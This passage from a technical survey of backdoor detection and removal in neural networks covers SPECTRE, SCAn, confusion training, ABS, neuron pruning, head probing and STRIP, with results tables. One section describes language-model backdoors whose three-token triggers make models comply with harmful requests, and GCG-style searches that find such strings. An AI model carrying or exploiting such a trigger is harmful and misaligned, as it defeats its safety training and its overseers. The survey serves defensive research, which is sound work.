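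The defender does not know which samples are clean, and whitening by the variance of the whole class would shrink the poison's direction along with the others until none stood out. SPECTRE therefore uses robust estimators, statistical methods that recover the mean and covariance of the majority even when a minority of the data is corrupt. (The covariance measures how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together.) With 4,096 activations per image, as in these experiments, such estimators need far more samples than the 5,000 in a CIFAR-10 class, so SPECTRE first reduces the activations to a smaller number of directions. Keeping too few can leave out the poison, while keeping too many brings in directions where clean data varies erratically.

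Hayase and colleagues also changed the score. Some attacks use several triggers, so the poison doesn't all lie in one direction, and a score along *v* alone misses much of it. Adding up a sample's squared distances in all directions, however, obscures a signal that lies in only one direction. SPECTRE's score includes every direction but gives more weight to the most stretched ones. In a test with 250 poisoned images and two triggers, it left 30 poisoned images in the data, compared with 97 for the single-direction score and 69 for the sum. SPECTRE removed the single-pixel backdoor at every amount of poison tested, but it still needs an estimate of how much poison there is.

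### SCAn and Beatrix

Rescaling helps when the poison lies apart from the clean samples in some direction. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that cover samples can bring the two groups together. If the trigger changes the label only for some classes, the network's output must also depend on the rest of the image, and the trigger no longer dominates the activations. Their attack, TaCT, made activation clustering much less effective. On a German traffic-sign data set, clustering caught 95% of the classes poisoned with ordinary backdoors without flagging a clean one, but catching the same share under TaCT meant wrongly flagging 78% of the clean classes.

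Their own detector, SCAn, uses information from all the classes. It treats a sample's activations *r* as a sum,

*r* = μ + *e*

where μ is the identity of the class and *e* is variation that follows the same pattern in every class. In face recognition, μ would be the person and *e* a smile or a turn of the head. A clean class has one identity. A poisoned class has two, because it contains samples from elsewhere.

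SCAn learns the pattern of variation, a covariance matrix *S*, from a clean reference set. For each class it then compares two explanations of the data, one with a single centre μ and one with two centres, μ₁ and μ₂. The statistic is

*J* = Σ [ *D*²(*r*, μ) − *D*²(*r*, μⱼ) ], with *D*²(*r*, μ) = (*r* − μ)ᵀ*S*⁻¹(*r* − μ)

where the sum runs over all samples in the class and μⱼ is the centre of the group to which SCAn assigns the sample. *J* measures how much better two centres fit than one. Two centres always fit somewhat better, so SCAn flags a class only if its *J* is far above those of the other classes. Multiplying by *S*⁻¹ rescales distances much as whitening does, but SCAn learns the scale from trusted samples across classes, where the poison cannot distort it.

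At the same 95% detection rate, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean classes under TaCT. A clean reference set equal to 0.3% of the training data was enough. SCAn's comparison between classes stops working if many of them contain poison. With a reference set of 1%, it began to miss poisoned classes once the attacker used eight triggers with different targets. SCAn also needs a fair number of poisoned samples. Tang and colleagues estimate that a version for checking inputs at run time becomes reliable only after processing about 50 of them.

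SPECTRE and SCAn both look for a group whose average activations differ from those of the clean samples. Poisoned samples can also differ in which neurons are active together. Suppose each clean sample in a class has activations of either (4, 0) or (0, 4), in equal numbers, and each poisoned sample has (2, 2). The poisoned samples then match the class average, so their spectral score is zero, the lowest possible. The product of the two activations still distinguishes the poison, because it is 0 for every clean sample and 4 for every poisoned one.

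A Gram matrix collects the products of activations for every pair of channels. Beatrix, a 2023 detector, uses Gram matrices to find samples whose activations combine in unusual ways compared with clean reference samples of the same class. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *SCR* that Beatrix caught 81% of poisoned samples on average across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, but only 37% across nine on CIFAR-100.

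### When the groups overlap

Poisoned samples may not separate from clean ones reliably enough for these detectors. In *PiDAn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) applied a standard classification algorithm to the activations of a poisoned class, with the poisoned samples labelled. In three such tests, it classified only 68% to 77% of samples correctly. A detector that has to find the groups without labels is unlikely to do better with a similar boundary.

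Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, examined what affects how well the activations of poisoned and clean samples separate. They plotted the activations of the target class in two dimensions, changing one condition at a time. When the trigger was blended into the whole image, the two groups were harder to distinguish at a poison rate of 0.1% than at 1%. Separation also differed between CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. For the Adap-Blend attack, separation was much stronger in a standard network with 11.2 million parameters than in a small one with 270,000.

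They then ran the detectors against eleven attacks, each at the lowest poison rate at which the attack still worked well. Adap-Blend and the related Adap-Patch target latent separability directly and, like TaCT, rely on cover samples. The table gives the true positive rates for these attacks and for the ordinary patch from *BadNets*.

| Data and attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
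|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, TaCT | 25.3% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 77.8% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | 51.6% | 0% | 0% | 90.2% | 96.2% |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 98.0% | 97.0% | 99.0% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Traffic signs, TaCT | 98.7% | 99.5% | 100% | 0% | 98.5% |
| Traffic signs, Adap-Patch | 64.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 94.2% |
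| Traffic signs, Adap-Blend | 43.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |

Spectral signatures had high detection rates on traffic signs, but it also flagged between 18% and 38% of the clean images there. On CIFAR-10, SCAn missed every sample poisoned by TaCT, the attack it was built to detect. Tang and colleagues had used 1,000 poisoned images in their own CIFAR-10 test, and the lower poison rate here probably explains much of the difference. Detection can fail even when the attacker does not know the defence. On CIFAR-10, activation clustering also found none of the samples poisoned by three attacks that were not designed to hide in the activations.

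A detector can be useful without finding every poisoned sample. On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE caught 78% of the Adap-Patch samples, and a model retrained on the remaining data had an attack success rate of 1.1%. With the other three detectors, the rate stayed above 99%.

### Confusion training

Qi and colleagues conclude that defenders should stop waiting for a difference to appear. Someone who controls the training can create one. Their method, confusion training, aims for a network that has forgotten how to classify ordinary images but still obeys the trigger:

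1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way, so that it learns any backdoor.
2. Continue training on two batches at a time. One comes from the suspect data, with its labels unchanged. The other comes from a clean reference set, with random wrong labels, and counts for more in the training error.
3. Flag every suspect sample for which the network still predicts the given label.

The wrong labels destroy the link between ordinary features and classes but not the link between the trigger and the target class, because the clean reference set contains no triggers. The method draws new wrong labels at every step so that the network cannot memorise them. It repeats the procedure for several rounds and discards the samples that the network fits worst in each one. Most of those are clean, so the share of poisoned samples among the rest rises with each round.

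Using 2,000 clean images, confusion training caught at least 94% of the poison from every attack on both data sets, with false positive rates of at most 3.5%. With 250 clean images, the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 rose as high as 21%, although a network retrained on the remaining images still reached an accuracy of over 91%. Two of the four network designs tested gave unstable results. Yang and colleagues later gave the method 300 clean images on CIFAR-10, and it caught none of the poison from two of their twelve attacks, one of them Adap-Blend.

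### A test on chest radiographs in 2026

The two methods from 2018 can still do well against a simple attack. In September 2026, Tamang tested them on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, a two-class set of small chest X-rays. The trigger was a 3×3-pixel white square, and each figure below is the average of five training runs.

| Data set and poison rate | Within-class share | AUROC, spectral signatures | Highest AUROC the scoring allows | TPR, activation clustering |
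|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiographs, 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 99.6% |
| Radiographs, 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 99.8% |
| Radiographs, 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0% |

The AUROC of spectral signatures falls as poison increases. Most of this decline occurs because Tamang replaces each score with its percentile within the class, to make scores comparable between classes. If poison makes up 28% of a class, the poisoned samples cannot all be in the top few percentiles, however well the method works. The fourth column, calculated from the class sizes, shows what the AUROC would be if every poisoned image outranked every clean image in its class. On the radiographs, spectral signatures came very close to this limit at all three rates. At the 1% rate, that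 meant finding 47 poisoned images in a class of 1,261.

Detection collapsed on CIFAR-10 at 10% even though the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered images. Tamang doesn't explain why spectral signatures failed, but the formula suggests a reason. Half of the target class was poison, and when the two groups are equally large, the class average lies halfway between them, so both get the same scores. In the two-activation example, a share of 50% gives both groups an average score of 26. Clustering probably failed because Tamang's version flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the class. It flagged nothing here.

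Clustering also raised false alarms on clean data. On CIFAR-10 with no poisoned images, it flagged about 3% of the images in two of five training runs and none in the other three. The runs differed only in their random starting values.

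## Scoring neurons and subnetworks to judge a whole model, from 2019

Fine-pruning needs no poisoned samples, but it doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor. From 2019, researchers looked for properties of individual neurons that would suggest the model has one, again without poisoned samples.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) changes the value of one neuron at a time and checks whether the model's output shifts to a single class. A trigger has to push almost any image into the target class, so a neuron that carries the backdoor should be able to do the same. The name stands for artificial brain stimulation, after the use of electric current to study living brains. The defender needs full access to the model and at least one clean image per class.

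1. Run a clean image through the network and record all activations.
2. Pick a neuron and hold the others in its layer at their recorded values. Set the chosen neuron to many different values and calculate the class scores each time.
3. For each class, note the largest rise in its score. Repeat this with images from the other classes and keep the smallest of these rises.
4. Subtract the second-highest class's rise from the highest class's rise. The result is the neuron's score.

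Suppose one neuron can raise the score for "car" by at least 1.1 on every image and no other class by more than 0.1, so the neuron scores 1.0. Another neuron can raise "car" by 1.3 and "lorry" by 1.2, probably because it responds to wheels, and it scores 0.1. Step 4 therefore filters out neurons that detect features common to several classes.

A neuron that detects a distinctive feature of one class can still score highly, so ABS takes the ten highest-scoring neurons and tries to build a trigger for each. It uses a form of trigger inversion, which is an optimisation search for a small input change that forces a model into one class. ABS searches for a small patch that strongly activates the chosen neuron but leaves the rest of its layer unchanged. Liu, Lee and colleagues expect this to fail for most ordinary neurons, because the same parts of an image influence many of them at once. If the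 search finds a patch, ABS adds it to clean images that the search did not use and measures the share that switch to the suspected class. It calls the model backdoored if this share is unusually high compared with the results for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

The test covered 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, most of them trained on CIFAR-10 or traffic signs. Poison rates were 1%, 9% or 50%. On CIFAR-10, the patches built from backdoored models changed the predicted label of 90% to 100% of images on average, depending on the network and trigger. The highest figure for a clean model was 80%. Liu, Lee and colleagues describe such results as a detection rate of over 90% in most cases, but the numbers behind this claim are the patches' average success rates, not the share of backdoored models that ABS identified, and they don't include a false positive rate.

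The clean models that reached 80% had a natural equivalent of a trigger. Patches resembling antlers made them classify other images as deer, because most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers. ABS cannot distinguish a shortcut planted by an attacker from one the network learned from clean data. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a later doctoral thesis from Purdue University, tries to separate the two by comparing the features of possible triggers with natural features.

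The same uncertainty affected a scan of 30 models from a public repository. A patch for one age classifier made it assign 88% of test images to the 25–32 age group, while the next-highest figure among 15 age classifiers was 57%. One gender classifier reached 86%, but others reached 83% and 80%. Nobody knew whether any of these models contained a backdoor, and the scan could not determine it.

ABS also relies on one neuron being enough to reveal the backdoor. To test this, Liu, Lee and colleagues trained networks with the backdoor spread over many neurons. ABS still detected all of them, but only after building triggers for 40 candidate neurons instead of ten. For TrojAI, a competition in detecting backdoored models, the researchers made the search less dependent on the chosen neuron. According to the published code for *ABS*, the patch then also had to raise the target class's score directly.

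### Disturbing every neuron at once

Other researchers returned to pruning and looked for a better criterion than average activation for choosing neurons. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, used the peak of a channel's activations across the image. They found that a backdoor distorts the peak more than measures that combine all positions. This makes sense for a small trigger, which may activate a channel strongly at only one place.

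Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, selected neurons by how sensitive the network is to changes in their weights. They multiplied each neuron's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its constant by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ could be different for every neuron but had to lie between −ε and ε. They then searched for the most harmful combination,

max over δ, ξ of *E*((1 + δ)*w*, (1 + ξ)*b*)

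where *E* is the error on a clean reference set. They compared one clean network with two backdoored ones, all trained on CIFAR-10. For the same limit ε, the backdoored networks made more errors. Most of their errors also fell into the target class, although the images contained no trigger and the search did not know which class the attacker had chosen.

Wu and Wang attribute this to dormant neurons that a small change can activate. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is 1.0 on a clean image and its constant is −1.1. The total is −0.1, so the neuron is inactive. With ε = 0.4, the search can multiply the weights by 1.4 and the constant by 0.6. The total becomes 1.4 − 0.66 = 0.74, and the neuron activates as if the trigger were present. If the weighted sum and the constant are both negative, no such change to the neuron's own parameters can activate it, and the search has to change the neuron's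 inputs from earlier layers.

To repair the network, Wu and Wang give each neuron a mask *m* between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights, and solve

min over *m* of [ α*E*(*mw*, *b*) + (1 − α) max over δ, ξ of *E*((*m* + δ)*w*, (1 + ξ)*b*) ].

The first term keeps the network accurate. The second makes it stable even under the worst disturbance, which the method recalculates as the masks change. Wu and Wang set α, the constant that balances the two terms, to 0.2. They then prune every neuron whose final mask is below 0.2 and leave the others unchanged. A ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11 million parameters but only 4,810 neurons in this sense, so the optimisation has few values to find and needs little data.

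With 500 clean images, adversarial neuron pruning reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2%, while fine-pruning reduced it to 21.3%. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points with adversarial neuron pruning and 2.0 points with fine-pruning. Against a trigger blended into the whole image, adversarial neuron pruning removed 233 neurons, about 5% of the total. The original pruning defence of 2018 had to remove at least two thirds of a layer.

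The masks rank the neurons and the threshold selects which ones to prune, but neither determines whether the model has a backdoor. Clean networks also respond to the disturbance, only less strongly. A more thorough search can make the selection worse. When Wu and Wang used ten search steps instead of one at ε = 0.4, the method pruned 296 neurons instead of 233, yet the attack success rate rose from 0.5% to 31%. They think so many neurons had become sensitive that the method could no longer pick out those that carried the backdoor.

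### Combining four clues

Hashemifar, Parsa and Zakeri-Nasrabadi (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration*, wanted a method that would work with only ten clean images, one for each class in CIFAR-10. They score each channel on four properties:

- **Activation:** how strongly the channel responds to clean images. A low value is suspicious, as in the pruning defence.
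- **Correlation:** how closely its activation follows that of other channels in the same layer. A low value is suspicious.
- **Sensitivity:** the spectral norm of its weights, which is the largest factor by which they can amplify a change in the input. A high value is suspicious.
- **Contribution:** how much the network's error changes with the channel's weights, measured by the average size of the gradient. A high value is suspicious.

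The suspiciousness score is

√( contribution / (correlation × activation) ) × sensitivity.

A channel that is half as active as another but otherwise identical therefore scores about 1.4 times as high. The method prunes every channel whose score exceeds its layer's mean by more than μ standard deviations.

Hashemifar and colleagues tested four attacks at a poison rate of 1%. Pruning with ten images reduced the average attack success rate from 99.9% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.1%. Adversarial neuron pruning with the same images left the average success rate at 50% and failed completely against the blended trigger.

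Hashemifar and colleagues conclude that their method detects and prunes backdoored neurons with more than 50% accuracy. Their experiments do not show that it finds more than half of the backdoored neurons, because they measured only attack success and clean accuracy. The researchers did not identify which channels carried the backdoor, so they could not count how many the score found.

They also tried each property separately. Sensitivity alone, which requires no data, reduced the average attack success rate to 6.5%. Low activation alone left the average at 83%, and the rate for the small patch from *BadNets* at 100%. At least in these networks, low activation was a poor guide to which neurons mattered.

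The threshold is hard to choose without knowing the trigger. Hashemifar and colleagues recommend a μ between 3 and 4, but at 4 the method pruned nothing from two of the four backdoored networks. They found this range by measuring the attack success rate at different settings, which a buyer cannot do. The rule would also flag channels in clean networks. If the scores followed a bell curve, about six of the 4,810 neurons in a clean ResNet-18 would lie more than three standard deviations above the mean. The method flags channels as candidates for pruning but includes no rule for how many flagged channels should make a buyer reject the model.

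### Testing the last part of the network

Some model-level detectors look for a distorted class instead of a neuron. MM-BD starts from random noise and, for each class, searches for an input that makes that class beat all others by the widest margin. An unusually wide margin suggests that the class is a backdoor target. BARBIE works on the subnetwork formed by the last layers and uses optimisation to look for anomalies in each class. It judges the whole model without naming the target class. Neither method needs clean images, but both repeat a search for every class, and BARBIE took more than five hours to check one model with 200 classes.

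*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* replaces these searches with random numbers. Let *h* be the activations that enter the head. If the head is a single layer, the score of class *c* is

*z*꜀ = *w*꜀ · *h* + *b*꜀.

When the trigger changes *h*, the target class must score higher than all others, whatever the original image showed. Training can achieve this by increasing the target class's weights or its constant, or by changing only a few weights. All of these tend to enlarge the region of activations in which the target class scores highest, so a random *h* should fall there more often.

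The defender feeds in *N* random vectors and averages the probabilities that the head assigns to each class:

*r*꜀ = (1/*N*) Σ *p*꜀(*h*ₙ).

If the largest average exceeds a threshold, the method flags the model as backdoored and that class as the target. The threshold for one group of ten-class models was 0.179, while an even split among the classes would give 0.1.

The random numbers must resemble the activations the head normally receives. Numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 suit networks whose activations cannot be negative. On ResNet-18, they gave a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%, compared with 81% and 8% for numbers drawn from a bell curve. On a variant whose activations can be negative, the TPR was 57% with uniform numbers and 98% with the bell curve.

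In the main test, with 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models, head probing caught 99.0% of the backdoored models and flagged 2.1% of the clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. A smaller comparison, with 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models, included the older methods. BARBIE caught 88% of the backdoored models but also flagged 59% of the clean ones. MM-BD caught 35% and flagged 19%.

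Head probing needs no images, but its developers used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the random numbers and the threshold for each network design. A buyer with a single model of an unfamiliar design has no such collection. Without a reliable threshold, the averages can still rank a set of models by suspicion. This worked well on mixed collections of clean and backdoored models, but someone must still decide how suspicious a model has to be to count as backdoored.

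### Results as networks grow

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* also reports a benchmark of 144 backdoored and 60 clean models to test the effect of network size. The models were ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers trained on CIFAR-10, with 48 backdoored and 20 clean models of each size. The backdoored models covered eight patch triggers, two target classes and poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%.

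| Network | BARBIE: backdoored flagged | BARBIE: clean flagged | MM-BD: backdoored flagged | MM-BD: clean flagged | Head probing: backdoored flagged | Head probing: clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 44 of 48 | 6 of 20 | 10 of 48 | 3 of 20 | 45 of 48 | 0 of 20 |
| ResNet-34 | 22 of 48 | 5 of 20 | 10 of 48 | 3 of 20 | 48 of 48 | 1 of 20 |
| ResNet-50 | 13 of 48 | 7 of 20 | 23 of 48 | 19 of 20 | 44 of 48 | 0 of 20 |

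BARBIE's detection rate fell from 92% on the smallest network to 27% on the largest, where it flagged a larger share of the clean models than of the backdoored ones. MM-BD's apparent improvement on ResNet-50 is misleading, because it flagged 95% of the clean models there and missed half of the backdoored ones.

This may be partly due to how the methods were compared. Head probing's developers ran all three and gave BARBIE the same number of search steps for every network size. They acknowledge that larger networks may need more steps, which would make BARBIE even slower.

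Head probing did not get steadily worse with size, but it missed a few backdoors at lower poison rates. It caught all 48 models poisoned at 10%, 46 of those at 5% and 43 of those at 1%. Even the 1% rate put 500 poisoned images into the training set.

Head probing also assumes that the backdoor detectably changes the head. Against attacks that broke this assumption, it detected only 11% of backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and 5% on traffic signs. Applying the probes one block earlier raised these figures to 92% and 89%, but the paper gives no false positive rate for that version. When each class is the target for another class, no single class stands out, so the method has to compare the whole pattern of averages with that of known clean models.

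### Selecting neurons in language models

A language model that writes free text has no short list of classes that a neuron could favour. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore look for neurons that behave differently when a trigger makes a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They had found that such a trigger makes the model's internal activations resemble those for harmless requests.

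Their method first searches for a trigger of three tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. It keeps a candidate if the candidate makes the model comply with enough of 50 harmful requests. It then averages each neuron's activation over harmful requests with the trigger, and compares this with a baseline from 100 harmless requests and the harmful ones without the trigger. It selects a neuron in two cases:

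- Both averages are positive, and the trigger raises activation by more than a fixed amount η and by more than a fraction λ of the baseline.
- The average changes sign and moves by more than η.

For one model, η was 1 and λ was 0.25. A neuron whose activation rises from 2.0 to 3.5 meets the first condition, but one whose activation rises from 6.0 to 7.2 does not, because the increase is only 20%. The method weakens the selected neurons by multiplying their weights by a small factor.

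Li and colleagues tested five open models with seven to nine billion parameters against four attacks. Weakening about 0.1% of the neurons reduced the average attack success rate from 65.2% to 2.9% for the triggers the search had found, and to 2.5% for the attackers' original triggers. The best of seven other defences left a success rate of 22.6%. The models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. On a model with 70 billion parameters, the success rate fell from 56.5% to 7.3%.

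Two details make these results harder to apply. Li and colleagues list the weakening factor as 0.01 in their settings but later call 0.1 the default, and they report that very small factors severely damage the model. They also required a candidate trigger to reach 90% of the original trigger's success rate, which a defender cannot calculate without knowing the original trigger.

The search also does not establish that a model was backdoored. Most of the triggers it found were meaningless strings unrelated to the originals. Li and colleagues adapted the search from GCG, which finds strings that make unpoisoned models comply with harmful requests. The triggers may therefore exploit a general weakness in the model's safety training, much as the antler patches exploited a natural feature of deer. Using the search as a detector would require knowing how often it finds equally effective strings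 in clean models, but Li and colleagues report results only for backdoored ones.

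## STRIP and the test for unnaturally stable predictions, 2019

A defender can also change a network's input and watch how its predictions respond, without inspecting its internals. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed an input-level detector of this kind in *STRIP*, short for "strong intentional perturbation". It needs the model's class probabilities and a set of clean images, but no weights, activations or training data.

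### A trigger that survives blending

Most attackers want a trigger that works on any image. Gao and colleagues use this property to detect triggered inputs. If the trigger decides the prediction whatever else the image shows, it should still do so after the defender superimposes a second image. A clean image has no feature this dominant, so its prediction should vary with the image laid over it.

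The STRIP paper demonstrates the test on handwritten digits, using a network with a backdoor that makes it predict 7 when a nine-pixel square appears in a bottom corner. Blending a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 in turn produced varying predictions. With the square added to the same 8, the network predicted 7 for all four blends. The contrast remained when several digits were each blended with 1,000 others.

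The square easily survives blending because ordinary digits leave the corners dark and so hardly cover it. Gao and colleagues also tested a heart-shaped trigger as large as the whole image. For text, they suggest replacing random words instead of blending, since most replacements would leave a trigger word in place.

### The procedure

For each incoming input *x*, the detector does the following:

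1. Make *N* copies of *x*. The main experiments used 100.
2. Draw *N* images at random from the clean reference set and superimpose one on each copy. Their labels do not matter.
3. Run the blended copies through the network and record the class probabilities for each.
4. Calculate the entropy of each copy's probabilities and average the results.
5. Reject *x* if the average is at or below a threshold.

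Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. If the network gives blended copy *n* the probabilities *y*₁ to *y*ₘ for its *m* classes, the entropy in bits is

*H*ₙ = −Σ *y*ᵢ log₂ *y*ᵢ

where the sum runs over the classes. It is 0 when the network is certain of one class. With ten classes, it reaches its maximum of 3.32 when all are equally likely. The score of the input is the average over all copies:

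*H* = (1/*N*) Σ *H*ₙ.

### Uncertainty is not disagreement

The argument for STRIP concerns whether the copies receive the same prediction, but this formula never compares one copy with another. It averages how unsure the network is about each copy separately. A different calculation would first average the probabilities over all copies and then take the entropy of the result. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) gives the relation between the two, which it uses to compare separately trained networks:

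entropy of the average prediction = average entropy + disagreement.

Disagreement here is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average distance of the individual predictions from their mean. STRIP's score includes only the first term on the right.

Two invented cases, each with two blended copies, show the difference. In the first, the network gives one copy a 100% probability of being a 5 and the other a 100% probability of being a 3. In the second, it splits the probability evenly between 1 and 7 for both copies. The last two rows of the table add a more typical clean input and a triggered one.

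| Case | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Average entropy (STRIP's score) | Disagreement | Entropy of the average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain but changing | 5: 100% | 3: 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unsure but constant | 1: 50%, 7: 50% | 1: 50%, 7: 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Typical clean input | 8: 60%, 5: 40% | 8: 40%, 3: 60% | 0.97 | 0.51 | 1.49 |
| Typical triggered input | 7: 100% | 7: 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

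STRIP gives the first case the same score as a triggered input and would reject it, even though its predictions are almost as unstable as possible. It would accept the second case, whose predictions do not change at all. The method works in practice because blending two images usually splits the network's prediction between their classes, so uncertainty and disagreement among predictions tend to rise together.

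How uncertain a network is about blended inputs depends on the data. In the tests below, clean inputs scored 0.97 on average for one CIFAR-10 network, which is the entropy of a 60/40 split between two classes. For the digit network, the average was only 0.196, about the entropy of a 97/3 split. The digit network was therefore confident about most blends, even though its predictions varied between them, and this left little room between clean and triggered scores. Adding the disagreement term might have widened the gap.

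Later papers do not always distinguish between the two quantities. *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022), which tests STRIP against backdoors with no single target class, describes the score as the entropy of the average prediction.

### Setting the threshold on clean data

The defender has no triggered inputs, so they must choose the threshold from clean ones. Gao and colleagues assume that the scores of clean inputs follow a bell curve, which their plots roughly confirm. The defender calculates the mean and standard deviation of the scores on clean images, then decides what share of legitimate inputs they are willing to wrongly reject. Gao and colleagues call this share the false rejection rate, which is the same as the false positive rate (FPR).

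For the digits with the square trigger, the mean was 0.196 and the standard deviation 0.074. On a bell curve, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the threshold for an FPR of 1% is

0.196 − 2.33 × 0.074 ≈ 0.024.

Gao and colleagues give 0.026, and the rounding of the mean and standard deviation is enough to explain the difference.

Entropy cannot be negative, so the bell curve must fail when the FPR is set low enough. At an FPR of 0.05%, the same calculation gives a threshold of about −0.05, which no input could reach. The actual FPR may also differ from the chosen one. If low scores are more common than the curve implies, the detector will reject more legitimate inputs than the defender intended. A defender with 2,000 clean images could avoid assuming a bell curve by using the twentieth-lowest score as the 1% threshold.

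The threshold is less certain when it is estimated from fewer images. If the defender of the digit network had only 100 clean inputs, the estimated threshold would have a standard error of about 0.014, more than half the threshold itself. The actual FPR would then typically fall between about 0.6% and 1.7%, even if the scores followed the curve exactly.

The threshold comes from the deployed model itself. Head random probing, by contrast, needed hundreds of other clean and backdoored models to set one.

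### Results on three image sets

Gao and colleagues tested five backdoored networks on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs each, blending every input with 100 images. Two networks classified MNIST digits, two classified CIFAR-10 photographs and one classified German traffic signs from the GTSRB collection. The backdoors worked on 99.86% of inputs with the square trigger and on 100% of inputs with the other triggers. The last column gives their false acceptance rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that the detector missed (1 − TPR).

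| Data and trigger | Mean score, clean inputs | Threshold for 1% FPR | Triggered inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 0.196 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST, heart | 0.189 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.081 | 0% |

On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the clean and triggered scores did not overlap. For the small CIFAR-10 trigger, the lowest clean score was 0.029 and the highest triggered score was below 0.00000001. With no misses among 2,000 inputs, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. Each row describes a single trained network, so the table does not show how much the results vary between networks.

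At an FPR of 1%, the detector missed 1.85% of inputs with the square trigger and none in the other three MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, which Gao and colleagues average to 0.46%. The overall miss rate of "less than 1%" in the abstract of *STRIP* is therefore true only as an average, and the text is wrong to add that it held in every case. Bringing the square trigger's miss rate below 1% required an FPR of 3%, at which the detector missed 0.75%.

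Gao and colleagues add that most of the triggered inputs the detector misses are harmless because the trigger failed on them. They examined ten missed images from a shallow CIFAR-10 network and found that the network did not classify six of them as the target class. This explanation fits the square trigger less well. The detector missed 37 of the 2,000 digits, but the backdoor's success rate was 99.86%, so it should have failed on only about three.

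The size of the network is a better explanation. The digit network had only two convolutional layers. When Gao and colleagues planted the same square in a network with eight layers, the detector missed none of the triggered inputs at an FPR of 1% and 0.03% of them at an FPR of 0.5%. On CIFAR-10, at an FPR of 1%, the detector missed 0.6% of triggered inputs with a two-layer network and none with the eight-layer network. They suggest that a larger network memorises the trigger more firmly, which lowers the scores of triggered inputs. It may also learn the ordinary classes in more detail, so blending disturbs clean inputs more.

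Further tests on CIFAR-10 varied the trigger:

- **Transparency:** Gao and colleagues made the small trigger between 50% and 90% transparent. At an FPR of 0.5%, the detector missed 0.10% of inputs with the faintest version and none with the others.
- **Size:** A cartoon cat at 70% transparency covered the whole image. The detector could still separate the two groups, but barely, with a lowest clean score of 0.0035 and a highest triggered score of 0.0024.
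- **Number:** Ten triggers in one network, each with its own target class, led to a miss rate of at most 0.1% at an FPR of 0.5%. When all ten shared one target class, the detector missed nothing.

STRIP's result for the large trigger gave it an advantage over Neural Cleanse and SentiNet, two other detectors of the time that become less effective as the trigger grows. Neural Cleanse, a trigger-inversion method, looks for a class that an unusually small change to the input can force the model to predict. SentiNet cuts out the region of the image that most influences the prediction.

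All these results depend on networks that had learned their triggers well. In the digit example, Gao and colleagues poisoned 600 of 50,000 training images, or 1.2%. (They count 44,000 clean images in the rest of the training set, which would make the rate slightly higher.) The experiment therefore does not show how STRIP performs at poison rates below 1%, where a network may learn the trigger too weakly for it to dominate a blended image.

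STRIP has also worked on other kinds of data. *STEP* (2026) reports that on audio it achieved AUROCs of 99.97% and 100% against two triggers, each an added sound that works on any recording.

### Time per input

A hundred blends require a hundred extra predictions for every input, so Gao and colleagues measured how few were enough on the traffic-sign network, a 20-layer ResNet. With about ten blends, the highest score for a triggered input was still below the lowest score for a clean one.

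Creating the ten blends took 0.1 milliseconds and classifying them took 6.025, so the check added 6.125 milliseconds to an ordinary prediction time of 4.63. If the prediction and the check run one after the other, the user waits about 10.8 milliseconds, 2.3 times as long as without the check. The blends do not depend on one another, so a defender with spare hardware can process them in parallel.

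A real defender cannot see when triggered and clean scores begin to overlap, so Gao and colleagues recommend increasing the number of blends until the standard deviation of the clean scores stops changing much. On the traffic signs, this rule also led to about ten blends. The rule cannot guarantee that the number of blends it selects is enough to expose an unknown trigger.

### Triggers that depend on the source class

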